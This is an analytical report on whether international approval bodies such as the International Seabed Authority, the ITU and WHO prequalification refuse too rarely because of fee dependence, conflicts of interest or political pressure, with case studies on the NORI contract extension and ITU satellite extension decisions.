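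Mining could make the Authority much more dependent on companies. A hypothetical mine that sold metal worth 1 billion dollars a year and paid a 4 per cent royalty would earn the Authority 40 million dollars a year. That is about 13 times what the holders of all 31 exploration contracts will pay, and more than twice the Authority's budget for 2027. Under the law of the sea convention, this income would first cover the Authority's running costs, and states could share the rest.

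That income is still far off. The Authority's members delayed the mining rules again in July 2026, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Legal experts cited in *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* argue that the Authority can't lawfully approve a mine until it also agrees how to share the benefits. At the Assembly that month, observers pointed to an independent report that tested the commercial and fiscal case for mining, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

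The ITU charges operators for processing satellite filings, but it can't spend the money until its Radiocommunication Bureau has published the filing, because its accounting rules don't count the payment as revenue before then. According to ITU minutes, payments deferred in this way came to 4,237,520 Swiss francs at the end of 2025. The Bureau's backlog was therefore holding up money that could have paid for staff to clear it. A Bureau official said this had helped persuade the ITU to lift a freeze on recruitment.

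Funding for WHO prequalification has shifted from donors towards fees. An outside assessment published by WHO (2019) found that donors had provided most of the money since the programme began, and that WHO introduced a new fee model in 2017. More than 500 manufacturers have since paid 144 million dollars, or about 16 million a year, according to WHO. Fee levels haven't changed in that time, although the work has grown. WHO expects to decide on a new model in 2026 and introduce it in January 2028.

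The department responsible for prequalification also receives money from WHO's member states and from donors, including the Gates Foundation, Unitaid, UNICEF and the Global Fund. Some of these donors pay for prequalified products and want more manufacturers to pass, because competition lowers prices, but a dangerous product would embarrass them too.

Unitaid, which buys health products for poorer countries, requested the 2019 assessment as part of a grant. The assessment estimated that each dollar spent on prequalification contributed to savings of 30 to 40 dollars, mainly because more manufacturers could compete. It also measured the size of the market open to prequalified products and the number of extra patients reached. Approvals improve all three figures, but a refusal that kept a bad vaccine off the market would not count towards the savings. A programme that has to impress donors with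 such figures therefore has some reason to favour approval even without fees.

### Why the timing of payment matters

A fee due on filing is the same whether the body approves or refuses, so it gives the body no financial reason to approve that application, only a reason to attract more applications. A charge that continues only after approval does give the body a financial reason to approve.

Under the seabed regime, each approval brings the Authority 100,000 dollars a year for 15 years, or 1.5 million in total, on top of the application fee. But the Authority must also supervise each contract, which it estimated in 2025 cost an average of 102,994 dollars a year. By that estimate, it would lose about 3,000 dollars a year on each contract.

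The incentive depends on the cost of adding one more contract, which is lower than the average cost because some expenses would barely change. The estimate includes 660,000 dollars for meetings of the Council and the Legal and Technical Commission, and about 37,000 for an annual meeting with contractors. If these costs and the overhead added to them stayed fixed while all others rose with the number of contracts, an extra contract would cost about 77,000 dollars a year. The Authority would then gain about 23,000 dollars a year, or about 350,000 over 15 years. This gives it a financial incentive, though a small one for an organisation with an annual budget of 15 million dollars.

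| Payment | When the applicant pays | What the payment rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed application fee | On filing | Attracting applications |
| Seabed annual charge | Every year of the contract | Approving exploration |
| Seabed royalty, if mining begins | When the mine produces | Approving mines |
| ITU filing charge | After the Bureau accepts the filing for review | Accepting and publishing filings |
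| WHO application fee | During the application | Attracting applications |
| WHO annual maintenance fee | After listing | Listing products |

The ITU's charge mostly rewards prompt publication. The Bureau publishes a coordination request long before it decides whether to record the frequencies, so it keeps the money even if its later finding is unfavourable. The ITU's finance department has asked the external auditor whether the accounting rules would let it count payments from the date of the invoice. That would make the ITU's budget easier to manage but remove the financial reward for publishing filings promptly.

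WHO's annual fees are a weaker reward for approval than they appear, because WHO invoices manufacturers retroactively and some pay late, pay only part or don't pay at all.

### Work, information and experts

The Seabed Authority has far fewer applicants than the ITU or WHO. Its revised budget provides for 57 posts, and nearly all the work of its contract compliance unit concerns the 31 exploration contracts. The Secretariat first requested 37.9 million dollars for 2027 and 2028, up 43 per cent, partly to prepare for mining. The Finance Committee, whose members come from the states that fund most of the budget, cut the increase to 16 per cent.

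An organisation that is preparing for mining has an interest in mining going ahead. In July 2026 the Authority extended the contract of Nauru Ocean Resources by five years, even though its parent, The Metals Company, had applied for American permits covering many of the same areas. Losing the contract would have cost the Authority only 100,000 dollars a year, less than 1 per cent of its budget, but one of the companies closest to mining would have been harder to replace. The extension was not necessarily a favour, because a contractor that meets the treaty's conditions is entitled to an extension.

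The ITU already has a long backlog of coordination requests and would benefit from fewer filings, so a need for work can't explain its leniency.

An approval body that relies on applicants' data can approve bad products even if none of its staff want to be lenient. Suppose a useless product has a 5 per cent chance of passing a trial by luck. A manufacturer that runs ten trials and submits only the best result has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of showing a pass. Even a strict reviewer would then approve the product, because the submitted evidence looks good. To prevent this, the body must know about every trial or collect some evidence itself.

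WHO does collect evidence. In 2025 it carried out 134 on-site inspections, and its procedure for snake antivenoms requires laboratory tests on at least two batches of each product. The ITU can check some claims against public information. Germany reported that it had suspended use of the COURIER-3 satellite system in November 2024, when two satellites left orbit. The ITU's Bureau noticed that the satellites had been far from their notified orbits since March 2024, and Germany accepted the earlier date.

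The Seabed Authority can't easily do the same several kilometres underwater. Its budget for protecting the marine environment is 930,000 dollars over two years, all for consultants, travel and workshops. A research ship plausibly costs 50,000 dollars a day, so the whole budget would pay for less than three weeks at sea. The Authority relies instead on contractors' surveys, which its staff spend much of April to June reviewing. UN archivists who visited in February 2026 found that the database of these surveys had no backup.

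The contractor also writes the environmental impact statement for its own equipment tests. While reviewing one from Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources in July, the Commission sent the institute more questions, according to Ocean News. Questions can expose gaps in the statement, but the institute will also supply most of the evidence in the answers.

That institute's scientists have also served on the Commission. Few people understand deep-sea geology and mining equipment, and many of them work for institutes that hold contracts. The law of the sea convention bars Commission members from having a financial interest in seabed exploration or mining. A salary from a public institute that holds a contract may not count as a financial interest, even though the scientist's research depends on the contract.

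The Commission's travel budget creates another possible conflict of interest. A voluntary fund that helps members from developing countries attend meetings was overdrawn by 115,418 dollars in June 2026. The next month, the Council encouraged contractors, among others, to contribute to the Authority's voluntary funds (International Seabed Authority, 2026). If contractors did pay for reviewers' travel, the sums would be small, but states could avoid the conflict at little expense by covering the travel costs themselves.

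The best evidence on whether such ties affect votes comes from the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied the votes of almost 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company that made the drug had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it as members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50 per cent chance of voting for the drug, these members would have a 60 per cent chance. For members who sat on that company's own advisory board, and on no competitor's, the odds were about five times as high as for members with no ties, which would raise the same 50 per cent chance to 83 per cent. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

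Experts with ties may also know the drug better or have good reasons to like it, so the difference may not all be bias. It may also rarely change the result of a vote. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) recounted the votes at 76 FDA committee meetings without the members who had conflicts of interest. The margins usually became less favourable to the drug, but the majority never switched sides.

### Deadlines and user fees

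In 1992 the US Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing drugs, and the agency promised in return to finish most reviews by set deadlines. The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing a drug, so the fees depend on speed and not directly on approval. But a reviewer who still has doubts near the deadline may find it easier to approve the drug than to write a refusal that will withstand a challenge.

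Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. They found that approvals had begun to bunch in the weeks before the deadlines. Among applications submitted since 1993, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). If 2 per cent of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 10 per cent of the pre-deadline drugs would be. The pre-deadline drugs also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

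The interval is wide because few drugs are withdrawn. FDA staff also found errors in the data, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, though the authors published corrections and stood by their main conclusion. A larger study by Carpenter and other colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

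Even so, the FDA didn't choose at random which drugs to approve just before the deadline. Difficult cases take longer, and they may have more safety problems whatever the deadline. The bunching is good evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA acted, but the evidence that they made its decisions worse is only suggestive. That evidence is also in some tension with Carpenter and Ting's finding that faster reviews were associated with fewer bad approvals, though a review can be fast without ending in a last-minute rush.

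The deadline studies provide little evidence on whether it matters that the money comes from companies. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Carpenter and other colleagues found that review times depended on how many staff the FDA had, and not much on whether fees or taxes paid for them. Government funding with the same deadlines might have caused the same rush.

The US patent office is a closer test of payment timing. It collects part of its fees on filing, but more than half of its patent income comes from fees for issuing patents and keeping them in force, which it loses when it refuses a patent. In *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (2013), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied what happened after 1991, when the office became almost entirely dependent on fees.

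The office earns more from patents in technologies where owners usually renew them, and from patents owned by large companies, because small ones pay reduced fees. Frakes and Wasserman found that after the change the office granted more of these patents relative to others. Better inventions or looser court rulings could have caused an overall rise in approvals, but they don't as easily explain a rise concentrated where approval brings in the most money. This is probably the best evidence that charges due after approval can make a public body more lenient.

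### Certifiers that compete for clients

In the European Union, private or public organisations called notified bodies certify riskier medical devices such as hip implants. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which may lose clients to another if it refuses too often. WHO and the ITU have no direct rival.

In a *BMJ* study, Thomas Hwang and colleagues (2016) followed 309 new devices that reached the EU market between 2005 and 2010. Of the devices approved first in Europe, 27 per cent had safety alerts or recalls, compared with 14 per cent of those approved first in the United States. After adjustment for other differences, the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe. Competition between certifiers may have contributed, but the United States also required more evidence that high-risk devices worked, and the study can't separate the two effects.

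A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

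Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the real figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment shows that a low failure rate can come from the way inspectors get their clients, but it changed payment, assignment and checking together, so the effect of each is unknown.

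An approval body that uses outside assessors could copy most of this design. It could collect the fee from the applicant, choose the assessor itself and have a second assessor repeat a sample of the work.

### Does dependence lead to leniency?

For dependence to explain few refusals, all of these claims have to be true:

1. The body needs something that applicants provide.
2. It gets more of it by approving than by refusing.
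3. The people who decide applications care about that gain.
4. They have enough discretion to act on it.
5. Nothing else, such as the body's reputation or pressure from member states, outweighs it.

At the Seabed Authority the first two claims hold for annual charges, but the amounts are small. The third is doubtful. Secretariat staff benefit most directly from a larger budget, but the Commission recommends and the Council decides. If an extra contract reduced the states' contributions by the full 100,000 dollars, a state paying the maximum rate of 22 per cent would save 22,000 dollars a year, and one paying the minimum rate would save ten dollars. These savings are too small to persuade any government to approve a bad plan of work.

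Royalties from mining could replace the states' contributions entirely and leave money to share, so the Council's members would gain from approving mines. The Authority's record on exploration is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat mining applications.

WHO's assessors work for the department that collects the fees, which makes the third claim more plausible. But WHO also needs buyers to trust its list. If UNICEF stopped relying on prequalification after a scandal, manufacturers would have much less reason to pay. The second claim does not hold for the ITU, because it keeps its charge whatever the Bureau later finds.

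Fees can also increase refusals by paying for better reviews. Suppose each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a fatal flaw. Three reviewers working independently would then have a 66 per cent chance of finding it between them. If fees paid for the two extra reviewers but also made the body ignore one in ten of the flaws it found, it would still act on 59 per cent of fatal flaws, almost twice as many as with one reviewer and no fees.

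A body can charge applicants fees and still turn them down, as the FDA does. Leonard Sacks and colleagues (2014), most of them at the agency, reviewed 302 applications for new drugs from 2000 to 2012, when fees already paid for much of its reviewing. The FDA approved half at the first attempt and 73.5 per cent eventually. The European Medicines Agency is funded mainly by fees and also issues negative opinions. The board of the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN carbon-offset scheme funded by project fees, rejected some projects.

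These bodies control access to something applicants can't easily get elsewhere. A drug company that the FDA refuses can't sell the drug to Americans through another regulator, so it has a strong reason to fix its application. Dependence on applicants is more dangerous when they can leave, as device manufacturers can leave a strict certifier. The Seabed Authority's contractors used to have no alternative, but at least one can now use the American permit route.

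## The political cost of refusing a state

States may also be reluctant to refuse an application because the applicant may retaliate against states that vote no, they may lose support for their own future applications, and the applicant may leave and carry on without approval.

### How refusing becomes expensive

A state can lose more than it gains by voting against an application, even when a refusal would benefit the members as a group. Suppose a bad plan would do 100 million dollars of harm, spread evenly over the International Seabed Authority's 172 members. Each member would save about 580,000 dollars if the plan failed. If the sponsoring state punished each opponent by withholding aid or trade worth 2 million, no member would gain by voting no, even if it had the deciding vote. Yet 24 opponents would together lose 48 million, less than half the harm the plan would do.

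The evidence that states reward votes is stronger than the evidence that they punish them. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, 2006) found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent while the country held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. A country that receives such rewards could lose them by voting against the donor's wishes.

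Approvals can provoke retaliation too. UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, admitted Palestine as a member in 2011. The United States then stopped paying its contribution, which was about 22 per cent of the budget. So fear of retaliation makes approval more likely only when the applicant's supporters can do more damage than its opponents.

In vote trading, members support each other's applications. Suppose a member expects to submit a plan worth 20 million dollars, and supporting the bad plan today would raise its future plan's chance of approval from 80 to 90 per cent. That increase is worth 2 million dollars to the member, far more than its 580,000-dollar share of the harm from the bad plan. A member with no plans to apply would need a different favour in return. Trades are easier to enforce when votes are public, because each side can check that the other kept its promise.

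When a state leaves an approval body, the body loses control over how that state carries out the activity. In September 2018 the International Whaling Commission voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling. Japan left the following June and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. But leaving also meant giving up its Antarctic whaling, which it had carried out under an exemption for research.

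### The dispute over NORI and TOML

The Metals Company owns two seabed contractors, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), which first applied to the Authority in 2008. In April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up permits for deep-sea mining, including in international waters, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). That month, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for permission to mine about 25,000 square kilometres.

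In early 2026, TMC USA filed a larger application for about 65,000 square kilometres. NOAA found in March that the application substantially complied with US law, according to a company statement in Marine Technology News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026). This finding let the review continue but did not grant a permit.

The Authority's Council reacted in July 2025 by asking the Legal and Technical Commission to inquire into contractors that might be breaking their contracts, and to look especially at actions that conflicted with the international seabed rules. The best account of what followed is the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's order in NORI's case, *Case concerning an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026).

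By mid-February 2026, all 21 contractors had told the Authority that nothing put them at risk of non-compliance. NORI added that the inquiry itself was unlawful. The Commission nevertheless decided that two contractors needed closer attention, and on 16 March the Authority sent NORI three questions:

- Had NORI done or planned anything that might help someone appropriate part of the international seabed outside the law of the sea convention?
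- Had it done or planned anything inconsistent with its exclusive rights under its contract?
- Had it shared exploration data with anyone outside the contract, or did it plan to?

NORI had until 31 May to answer. In April it asked for the legal basis of the questions and the procedure the Commission would follow. The Commission's chair replied that she couldn't take a position before the Commission had discussed the matter, but its next meeting began on 29 June, about a month after NORI's answer was due. The Authority later offered to move the deadline to 5 July and hold talks, but NORI declined.

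By then both contractors had sued the Authority in the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber. Their cases, filed on 5 June, were the first contested cases the Chamber had received. NORI accepted that the Authority could ask questions and decide which contractors to examine, but objected that the Authority had singled it out without warning, evidence or a chance to respond. The Authority replied that it had so far only asked for information, so NORI had suffered no harm, and that the convention barred the Chamber from reviewing its discretionary decisions.

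The suit affected NORI's request for a five-year extension of its contract, which was due to run out in July. The International Seabed Authority's *Applications for the extension of approved plans of work for exploration* (2026) shows that NORI applied on 19 January, two days before the deadline. After the Chamber's president told both sides on 29 June not to undermine any order the Chamber might make, the Authority advised the Commission to stop work on the extension.

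On 7 July the Authority told the Chamber that the Commission would go ahead after all. It gave three reasons: NORI wanted the extension, the Commission's recommendation would not be final, and letting the contract expire would probably cause another dispute. Three days later the Commission recommended approval.

### What the Chamber ordered

On 18 July the Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process in both the inquiry and the extension. The Authority also had to explain its procedure and its questions and give NORI a reasonable time to answer. Both sides had to cooperate and avoid making the dispute worse.

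TOML won the same protections in a parallel order, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). The Chamber declined both companies' requests to suspend the inquiries.

The measures were temporary, so the Chamber only had to find that the companies' claimed right to due process was plausible and at urgent risk. It did not decide whether the Authority had violated that right or whether the companies had broken their contracts.

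The Chamber's findings on the Authority's discretion matter most for future refusals. The Chamber agreed that it could not second-guess how the Authority judges a contractor's compliance or an extension request. But it treated due process as a separate legal duty, which it could enforce while an inquiry was under way. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers this the most consequential finding. A contractor can now sue without waiting for a penalty, so the Authority faces some legal risk even when it is only preparing to refuse or punish one.

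In *Before Exploitation Begins*, Hong (2026) interprets the orders as preserving the Authority's supervisory role while adding safeguards. That seems right, since the Authority can still investigate NORI and eventually act against it, but has to prepare the case more carefully.

### The extension

Two days after the orders, the Council extended NORI's contract for five years from 22 July 2026 (International Seabed Authority). NORI therefore keeps its exclusive right to explore and, as Mongabay notes, its path to a mining application through the Authority.

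In the International Seabed Authority's *Application for extension of the contract for exploration for polymetallic nodules* (2026), the Commission reasoned that NORI had made good-faith efforts to meet its contract, but that circumstances beyond its control had kept it from finishing its preparations to mine. This seems inconsistent with its parent company's application to begin commercial mining under American law. Both could be true if NORI lacked only the legal groundwork, since the Authority has no mining rules, but the Commission's short report does not specify which preparations NORI couldn't complete.

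Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) covers the debate, in which Nauru, now officially called Naoero, said the Commission's endorsement kept decisions about contractors tied to established rules. Tonga also welcomed the recommendation. In PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026), Nauru's government said it wanted to protect its role as a sponsoring state and keep the system workable for small island states.

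In a press release on the day of the Council's decision, The Metals Company's chief executive, Gerard Barron, said contractors that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars should know the factual and legal basis of any inquiry into them (The Metals Company, 2026). The investment explains why the company would fight a vague accusation, but it doesn't show that NORI complied with its contract.

The United States, which is not a member of the Authority, also spoke. It said its notices recorded only that it had received applications, not whether it would grant them. That was a fair description in July, but the United States didn't address whether a company with a contract from the Authority should have applied to another government at all.

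Greenpeace questioned whether NORI had acted in good faith, because data collected under its contract had informed the American applications. It warned that companies could take a lack of consequences as permission to mine unilaterally. Greenpeace International also claims that a revised sponsorship agreement between Nauru and NORI, dated May 2025, shows that NORI was preparing for unlawful mining. The agreement would be relevant evidence for the inquiry, but Greenpeace campaigns against all deep-sea mining, so its reading needs checking against the text.

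According to the Bulletin, no Council member opposed the extension outright. France, Germany, Spain and several others said approval should not limit any later action arising from the inquiry, while Costa Rica and Chile wanted a contractor's record of compliance to count in such decisions. Members could therefore approve the extension without saying that NORI had behaved well.

Separating the two questions has a weakness, because if NORI did misuse its data, that breach would seem relevant to both. An extension depends on whether a contractor made good-faith efforts to comply with its contract, and the inquiry concerns whether it may have broken that contract.

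### After July 2026

The Council asked the Commission to give the two contractors the information they needed by the end of the Authority's next annual session, normally in July 2027. Greenpeace International (2026) complained that the inquiry had no clear deadline. The Council set a date for explaining the questions, but not for answering them or reaching a conclusion. Mining under an American permit could easily start before the inquiry ends.

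TOML's position is less certain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority* both report that it has applied for an extension. It wasn't on the Authority's list of eight applications in January 2026 or among the three the Council decided in July, probably because its application wasn't due until around July 2026. TOML signed its 15-year contract in January 2012, and applications are due six months before a contract ends.

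TOML's contract would then end before the Council's usual March meeting. In its own case, NORI argued that a contract automatically continues until the Council can decide on a pending request. If so, delay protects the contractor, because the Authority can't let a contract lapse by failing to decide. The Commission seemed to assume otherwise when it warned that NORI's contract would expire.

In November 2026 The Metals Company said that NOAA should decide on its application by mid-December, according to a Reuters report in Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The company's shares rose 13 per cent that morning, which suggests that investors see value in the American route.

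### Why the Council said yes

Fear of retaliation by the sponsoring state is unlikely to explain why refusals are rare. Nauru has roughly 12,000 people and little economic power, so it would be among the easiest states to refuse if this fear were the main obstacle. The United States could retaliate more effectively, but there is no public evidence that it threatened anyone over the extension.

Vote trading is more plausible, though also unproven. Requests from a German institute and a Chinese association were on the agenda the same day, and the Council approved all three in identical terms. Germany and China both sit on the Council and had reason to avoid closer scrutiny of the extension criteria, so they wouldn't have needed a deal with Nauru to keep quiet.

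The case is also consistent with a fear that applicants will leave. The American route gave NORI's parent an alternative, which weakened any threat from the Authority. Suppose a contract is worth 100 million dollars to a company with no alternative. If there is a 70 per cent chance that an American permit would serve just as well, losing the contract costs the company 30 million on average. Faced with a 30 per cent chance of refusal, the company would then spend at most 9 million on improving its plan, compared with 30 million if it had no alternative.

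The Authority's power to demand information from NORI comes partly from the contract, so refusing an extension might even have reduced its control over NORI while the parent company continued with its American application. Members that strongly opposed unilateral mining could therefore have had a good reason to extend the contract.

Legal exposure is the explanation with the most direct evidence. The Commission cited the risk of another dispute when it decided to resume work. The Authority had also promised the Chamber at the hearing on 3 July that it would keep the extension separate from the inquiry, so it could hardly use the inquiry as a reason to refuse. But this evidence better explains why the Commission considered the request on time than why it recommended approval.

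The simplest explanation is that the test was lenient and NORI met it. The Council granted nine extensions in 2026, most of them to contractors with no known application in the United States. One went to Interoceanmetal, a consortium sponsored by Russia, Cuba and four other states, whose contract the Council had already extended twice (International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council of the ISA* (2026)). NORI was asking for its first extension.

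A single approval is weak evidence of whether the Council judged a request on its merits alone or also feared that the state would leave. If the Council would grant 97 per cent of such requests on their merits alone and 99 per cent when it also feared exit, that fear would make an approval only about 1.02 times as likely. Better evidence would have to come from cases where the two explanations predict clearly different results.

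| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The request met the test | Independent reviewers who don't know the contractors' names rate NORI's file as highly as the other approved ones |
| Legal exposure | Internal advice or minutes show that members wanted to refuse but expected to lose in court |
| Fear of exit | Contractors with an American application get easier terms than similar contractors without one |
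| Vote trading | States with requests of their own support weak applications more often than other members do |
| Keeping control | Members say privately that they would have refused if the Authority could still have supervised NORI |

A decision by NOAA would also help test whether fear of exit had held the Authority back, though the evidence would be ambiguous. If NOAA granted the permit and the company began to mine, the Authority would have less to lose by ending NORI's contract. A termination soon afterwards would fit that explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that mining had given the Authority the proof of a breach it had lacked.

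### A test at the World Heritage Committee

Decisions by UNESCO's World Heritage Committee allow a more systematic test, because independent experts rate each application before the states decide. Countries nominate cultural and natural sites for the World Heritage List. The International Council on Monuments and Sites (ICOMOS) assesses the cultural ones and recommends listing the site, requesting more information, deferring the application for more substantial work, or rejecting it. The committee's 21 member states then decide.

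World Heritage listing doesn't give permission to carry out an activity, so the World Heritage Committee is not an approval body in the sense used for the other cases. Its decisions are still useful for studying favouritism, because states apply to other states and the experts' advice is public. A country can't normally nominate a rejected site again, so it has a strong reason to withdraw a nomination it expects the Committee to reject.

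In *The Politicization of UNESCO World Heritage Decision Making*, Enrico Bertacchini, Claudia Liuzza and colleagues (2016) used the Committee's records from 2003 to 2012 to compare what ICOMOS recommended for cultural sites with what the Committee decided. The Committee often gave a nomination a better result than ICOMOS had advised, and seldom a worse one. The nominating country's political influence helped explain the difference.

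This design is useful because it compares the Committee's decisions with expert advice. If 80 per cent of Committee members' nominations succeeded, against 60 per cent of other countries', the reason might simply be that members nominate better sites. But if the Committee listed half of the members' sites that ICOMOS had recommended deferring, and only 30 per cent of other countries' sites with the same recommendation, quality would be a less convincing explanation.

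Earlier work counted each country's sites on the list. Bertacchini and Donatella Saccone (2012), in *Toward a Political Economy of World Heritage*, linked higher numbers to economic weight and participation in the Committee. Bruno Frey, Paolo Pamini and Lasse Steiner (2013), in *Explaining the World Heritage List*, also found that political factors unrelated to a site's value mattered, including UN Security Council membership. These totals are weaker evidence about refusals, because a rich country can afford to prepare more nominations and may get more sites listed even if the Committee treats every country equally.

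If Committee members have an advantage, vote trading could explain it, but their diplomats also learn what colleagues want to see in a nomination. If large economies have an advantage, other states may be hoping for reward or fearing retaliation, but rich countries can also hire better consultants. In *States of Conservation*, Lynn Meskell (2014) described the pacts that states form around Committee decisions, which makes vote trading more plausible but doesn't show how many results it changed.

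Researchers could test for trading more precisely using records of which countries spoke in support of which others. If members trade support, India should be more likely to support a weak Brazilian nomination after Brazil has supported a weak Indian one than other members with similar interests are. Researchers could also check whether a country's advantage disappears when it leaves the Committee. An advantage based on trading should fade as the country loses its vote, whereas one based on knowledge of the procedure should last longer.

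States can also have influence without economic weight. In 2012 the Committee listed the Church of the Nativity in Bethlehem by 13 votes to 6, although ICOMOS had advised against using the emergency procedure. Palestine was neither rich nor a Committee member, and the United States opposed the listing, but many members supported the Palestinian cause for their own political reasons.

The experts may also be wrong. Critics have long complained that the list favours European monuments, and some Committee decisions may correct a bias in the advice. A weak listing also does other countries little harm, so they have less reason to resist it than to resist mining on a shared seabed or interference with their satellites. The studies show that politics can change decisions even when expert advice is clear, but the size of the effect may be different at other bodies.

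### Do clear rules make refusals acceptable?

Thomas Franck, an international lawyer, argued in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) that states feel more bound by rules that are clear and consistently applied. On this more hopeful view, states put up with unwelcome decisions made under such rules, and a refusal causes political trouble mainly when it looks like a choice to punish a particular state.

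The seabed record offers some support. India is far more powerful than Nauru, yet it kept its other contracts and signed a new one while Sri Lanka's claim held up India's application for cobalt-rich crusts. The claim would have stopped any other applicant for the same seamount. Some states have stayed in the ITU even after the Radio Regulations Board, which decides under written criteria, refused them extra time for satellites.

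NORI's suit fits this view because its strongest arguments were about unclear procedure, although the company also has obvious commercial reasons to resist an inquiry. The Commission had written in 2024 that contractors should know in advance what penalties they might face, and had noted that the rules gave no express basis for publicly naming contractors that merely responded badly to its questions. NORI would have had much less to complain about if a clear rule on applying to another government for the same seabed had been adopted before anyone did so.

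Clear rules don't always protect a body from a large state that no longer accepts its decisions, though. States that lose disputes at the WTO have usually changed the offending measure or reached a settlement. But the United States objected for years to the rulings of the WTO's Appellate Body, saying the judges had exceeded their powers, and blocked the appointment of new judges until the appeals system stopped working in December 2019.

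Equal treatment can also make the first refusal harder. After so many approved extensions, any contractor the Council refuses will compare itself with the others. NORI did this before the Council had made a decision. It claimed a right to non-discriminatory treatment and, according to Mondaq, alleged that the Authority had handled its extension request differently from other applicants'. To refuse a contractor without appearing to target it, the Council would need to say beforehand what conduct counts against an extension and check all 21 contractors for it.

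## Cases in which international bodies do refuse

The ITU's Radio Regulations Board decides extension requests by applying one published test to every state, and it gives written reasons. It refused extensions to the United Kingdom in November 2025 and Australia in July 2026. The Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) decided which projects could earn carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol, and it rejected more than 200.

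### The test for extra time

To put frequencies into use at a geostationary position, an operator must keep a suitable satellite within half a degree of it for 90 days in a row. If the operator misses the seven-year deadline, the state has to file again behind everyone who filed in the meantime.

A request based on force majeure, one of the two grounds for an extension, must meet four conditions, according to ITU guidance:

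- The event was beyond the control of the state and its operator.
- Nobody foresaw it or, if it was foreseeable, nobody could have avoided it.
- It made meeting the deadline impossible.
- It actually caused the missed deadline.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a rocket explodes in January and the deadline is in June, but the satellite would not have been finished until September. The operator would have missed the deadline even without the explosion. The Board therefore wants to know when construction began, how far it had got before the event, and when the operator signed its manufacturing and launch contracts.

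A Canadian request shows how the second condition works. The operator, Kepler, learned before launch that two satellites had a propulsion fault, but they were already on the rocket and it was too late to change them. The Board decided that the problem had been foreseeable but inevitable, and granted the extension.

The Board also limits how much time it gives. It adds nothing for possible future launch delays, because the state can make another request if they happen. It cannot relax a rule because an operator has a good reason for being slow, such as using electric propulsion, which saves fuel but takes months longer to reach orbit. It can take the slower journey into account only once a request has qualified.

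### Counting the Board's decisions

The figures below come from ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 100th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025) and its *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), which covers the meeting that ended on 3 July 2026.

| Meeting | Requests | Granted | Sent back for more information | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 | 3 (Canada, India, Indonesia) | 4 (Iran twice, Oman, South Korea) | 1 (United Kingdom) |
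| July 2026 | 5 | 0 | 4 (Italy, Liechtenstein, Oman, Thailand) | 1 (Australia) |
| Total | 13 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

The Board refused 2 of the 13 requests (15 per cent), or 2 of the 5 it finally decided (40 per cent). With five final decisions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second rate runs from about 5 to 85 per cent. Oman's case appears twice because it was still unresolved in July.

Canada got the full extension it wanted. India probably did too, since the Board said the length it requested was justified. Indonesia's extension ran to the end of February 2026, when the manufacturer expected the satellite to reach its position, but it isn't clear whether Indonesia had asked for longer. So there is no confirmed case of a partial grant.

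The table leaves out two other November decisions because neither state asked for an extension. Cyprus asked for leniency for a satellite that had drifted from its position after about 49 days instead of staying for 90. Nigeria asked the Board to reconsider an earlier decision. The Board refused both requests, and told Nigeria that it could not revisit an unfavourable decision on the basis of efforts made afterwards. Including these two decisions would raise the refusal rate to four out of seven final decisions.

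According to ITU minutes, the Board had ten more requests on its agenda in March 2026, including a second one from Canada. Two of them, from Oman and Italy, came back before the Board in July, so at least those two had not ended in an extension. In late October the Board granted one request from Liechtenstein and refused another. That brought its refusals to three of the seven requests known to have reached a final decision.

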